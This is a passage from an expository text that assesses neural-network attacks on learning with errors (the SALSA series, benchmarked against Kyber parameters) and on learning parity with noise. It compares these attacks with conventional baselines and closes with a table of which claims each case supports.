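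A network that has learned to predict a·s for one secret s cannot predict samples from another secret s′. Its predictions are off by a·(s − s′), which for random a and a prime q is equally likely to be any number modulo q, so they are no better than guesses. Researchers can still apply the same procedure to the new secret, by training a new network and reading the secret from it. To show that the procedure is reliable, they have to repeat it on many new secrets and report how often it fails.

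The original *SALSA* worked for secrets of up to 128 entries, each 0 or 1, with at most four ones. A computer can quickly try all 11 million candidates, so these first results showed that a network could find such a secret but did not make the problem easier. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Sotáková and colleagues, 2023) reached 350 entries with up to 60 ones. There are about 2²²⁷ such secrets, too many to try. *SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) reached 1,024 entries, again with few ones.

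Much of this progress came from preparing the data with lattice reduction, a conventional tool that looks for combinations of samples with small entries. For example, subtracting a sample with a = (43, 60) from one with a = (40, 62) gives a sample with a = (−3, 2). If the entries of s are 0 or 1, a·s lies between −3 and 2 and never wraps around the modulus, so b is almost an ordinary sum. The error grows, however, because the errors of the two samples combine. This preparation also lets the attacker make a large training set from few original samples. *SALSA PICANTE* needed only four original samples per entry of the secret, while the first version needed millions.

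This helps explain why training can work despite Takhanov's bound on the gradient, which is strongest when the outputs for different inputs look independent. Prepared samples have small entries, and their outputs are far from independent. The preparation also makes it harder to tell how much the network contributes, because lattice reduction is the core of the conventional attacks too.

Jiang, Wen and Chen judged in *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks* (2023) that the first SALSA attack could not yet compete with conventional algorithms. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) later compared attacks using the parameters of Kyber, a standardised key-exchange scheme. SALSA recovered secrets with nine to 11 non-zero entries in 28 to 36 hours, as did Cool and Cruel, a statistical method that uses lattice reduction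 but no neural network. One standard lattice attack had found no secrets after more than 1,100 hours.

SALSA did well compared with that lattice attack. But Cool and Cruel is the better baseline for measuring what the network itself contributed, and its results were similar to SALSA's. Real Kyber secrets also have hundreds of non-zero entries, so neither method comes close to breaking Kyber as people use it.

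### Learning parity with noise

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same problem with q = 2. The secret s and each input a are strings of n bits, and the label is

b = a·s + e mod 2,

where e is 1 with probability τ and 0 otherwise. Without noise, this is the secret parity that Gaussian elimination solves at once but gradient descent struggles with as n grows.

Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on such samples, with τ as high as 0.498. At that level, even someone who knows the secret agrees with only 50.2% of the labels. A network that had learned the parity perfectly would therefore score barely above chance on noisy labels, so they measured accuracy on noise-free labels. With unlimited fresh 20-bit samples, some networks learned the parity perfectly.

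The table compares the time in seconds with that of a conventional method that picks 20 samples, assumes they contain no errors, and solves them by Gaussian elimination.

| Noise τ | Network | Guessing and elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 70 | 5.76 |
| 0.49 | 197 | 22.0 |
| 0.495 | 323 | 312 |
| 0.498 | 730 | 6,407 |

The network was nearly 100 times slower than the conventional method at the lowest noise level and almost nine times faster at the highest. The comparison is rough because the network ran on one graphics processor and had to reach 80% accuracy on clean labels, while the conventional method ran on a 64-core processor and had to recover the secret in at least seven of ten attempts.

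The conventional method is also a weak baseline when the noise is this high. At τ = 0.498, a random choice of 20 samples contains no errors about once in a million tries, which is hardly better than guessing the 20-bit secret. The Walsh-Hadamard transform, a standard technique, compares all 2²⁰ possible secrets with the data at once. After the samples are tallied, it needs about 21 million additions, which take an ordinary computer well under a second. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their networks with this technique.

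Accuracy on new test inputs is also weaker evidence of learned structure here than it was for Speck. There are only 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so a network with unlimited samples may have seen every one. A table could then predict labels by storing the most common one for each string. At τ = 0.498, it would need about 44,000 copies of each string, or 46 billion samples in total, to reach 80% accuracy.

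In a later experiment, Jiang and colleagues used conventional steps to reduce a 125-bit problem to a 26-bit one with about 110 million samples. They tried all values for six of the bits and gave the remaining 20-bit problem to the network. Each 20-bit string then occurs about 105 times on average, and a table of each string's most common label would score about 51.6%. The network reached what they call moderate accuracy, which was enough to recover the 26 bits in 66 minutes with Gaussian elimination. As with LWE, anyone can check the recovered secret on unused samples.

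Solving the whole 125-bit problem took about 3.5 hours, compared with 4.22 days in an earlier experiment by others. But Jiang and colleagues also cite a conventional attack that prepared the samples better and solved a 150-bit problem at the same noise level in under five hours. The network replaced one part of the attack, and improving the sample preparation helped at least as much.

With few samples, the networks memorised them all and did poorly on new ones. Weight decay helped considerably. The same networks could therefore learn the secret or only memorise the noisy samples, depending on the amount of data and the training method.

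### What each case supports

| Case | What was new in the test | Baseline | Evidence of structure | Valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-reduced Speck32/64 | Plaintexts and key of every pair | 50% for guessing; 75.8% at six rounds for the table of differences | The network beat the table and detected masks. Methods without a network reproduced its scores. | The network recognises pairs with one starting difference under new random keys, for up to eight of 22 rounds |
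| Learning with errors | Samples within a run; a new secret needs a new network | The number of possible secrets; conventional attacks with the same preparation | The recovered secret leaves only small errors on unused samples | The procedure finds sparse secrets of the tested sizes, one network per secret |
| Learning parity with noise | Random inputs, many of which may have occurred in training at 20 bits; same secret | 50% on clean labels; the time that conventional methods need | High accuracy on clean labels, and a secret that anyone can check on unused samples | At high noise and small sizes, the network is faster than guessing and elimination |
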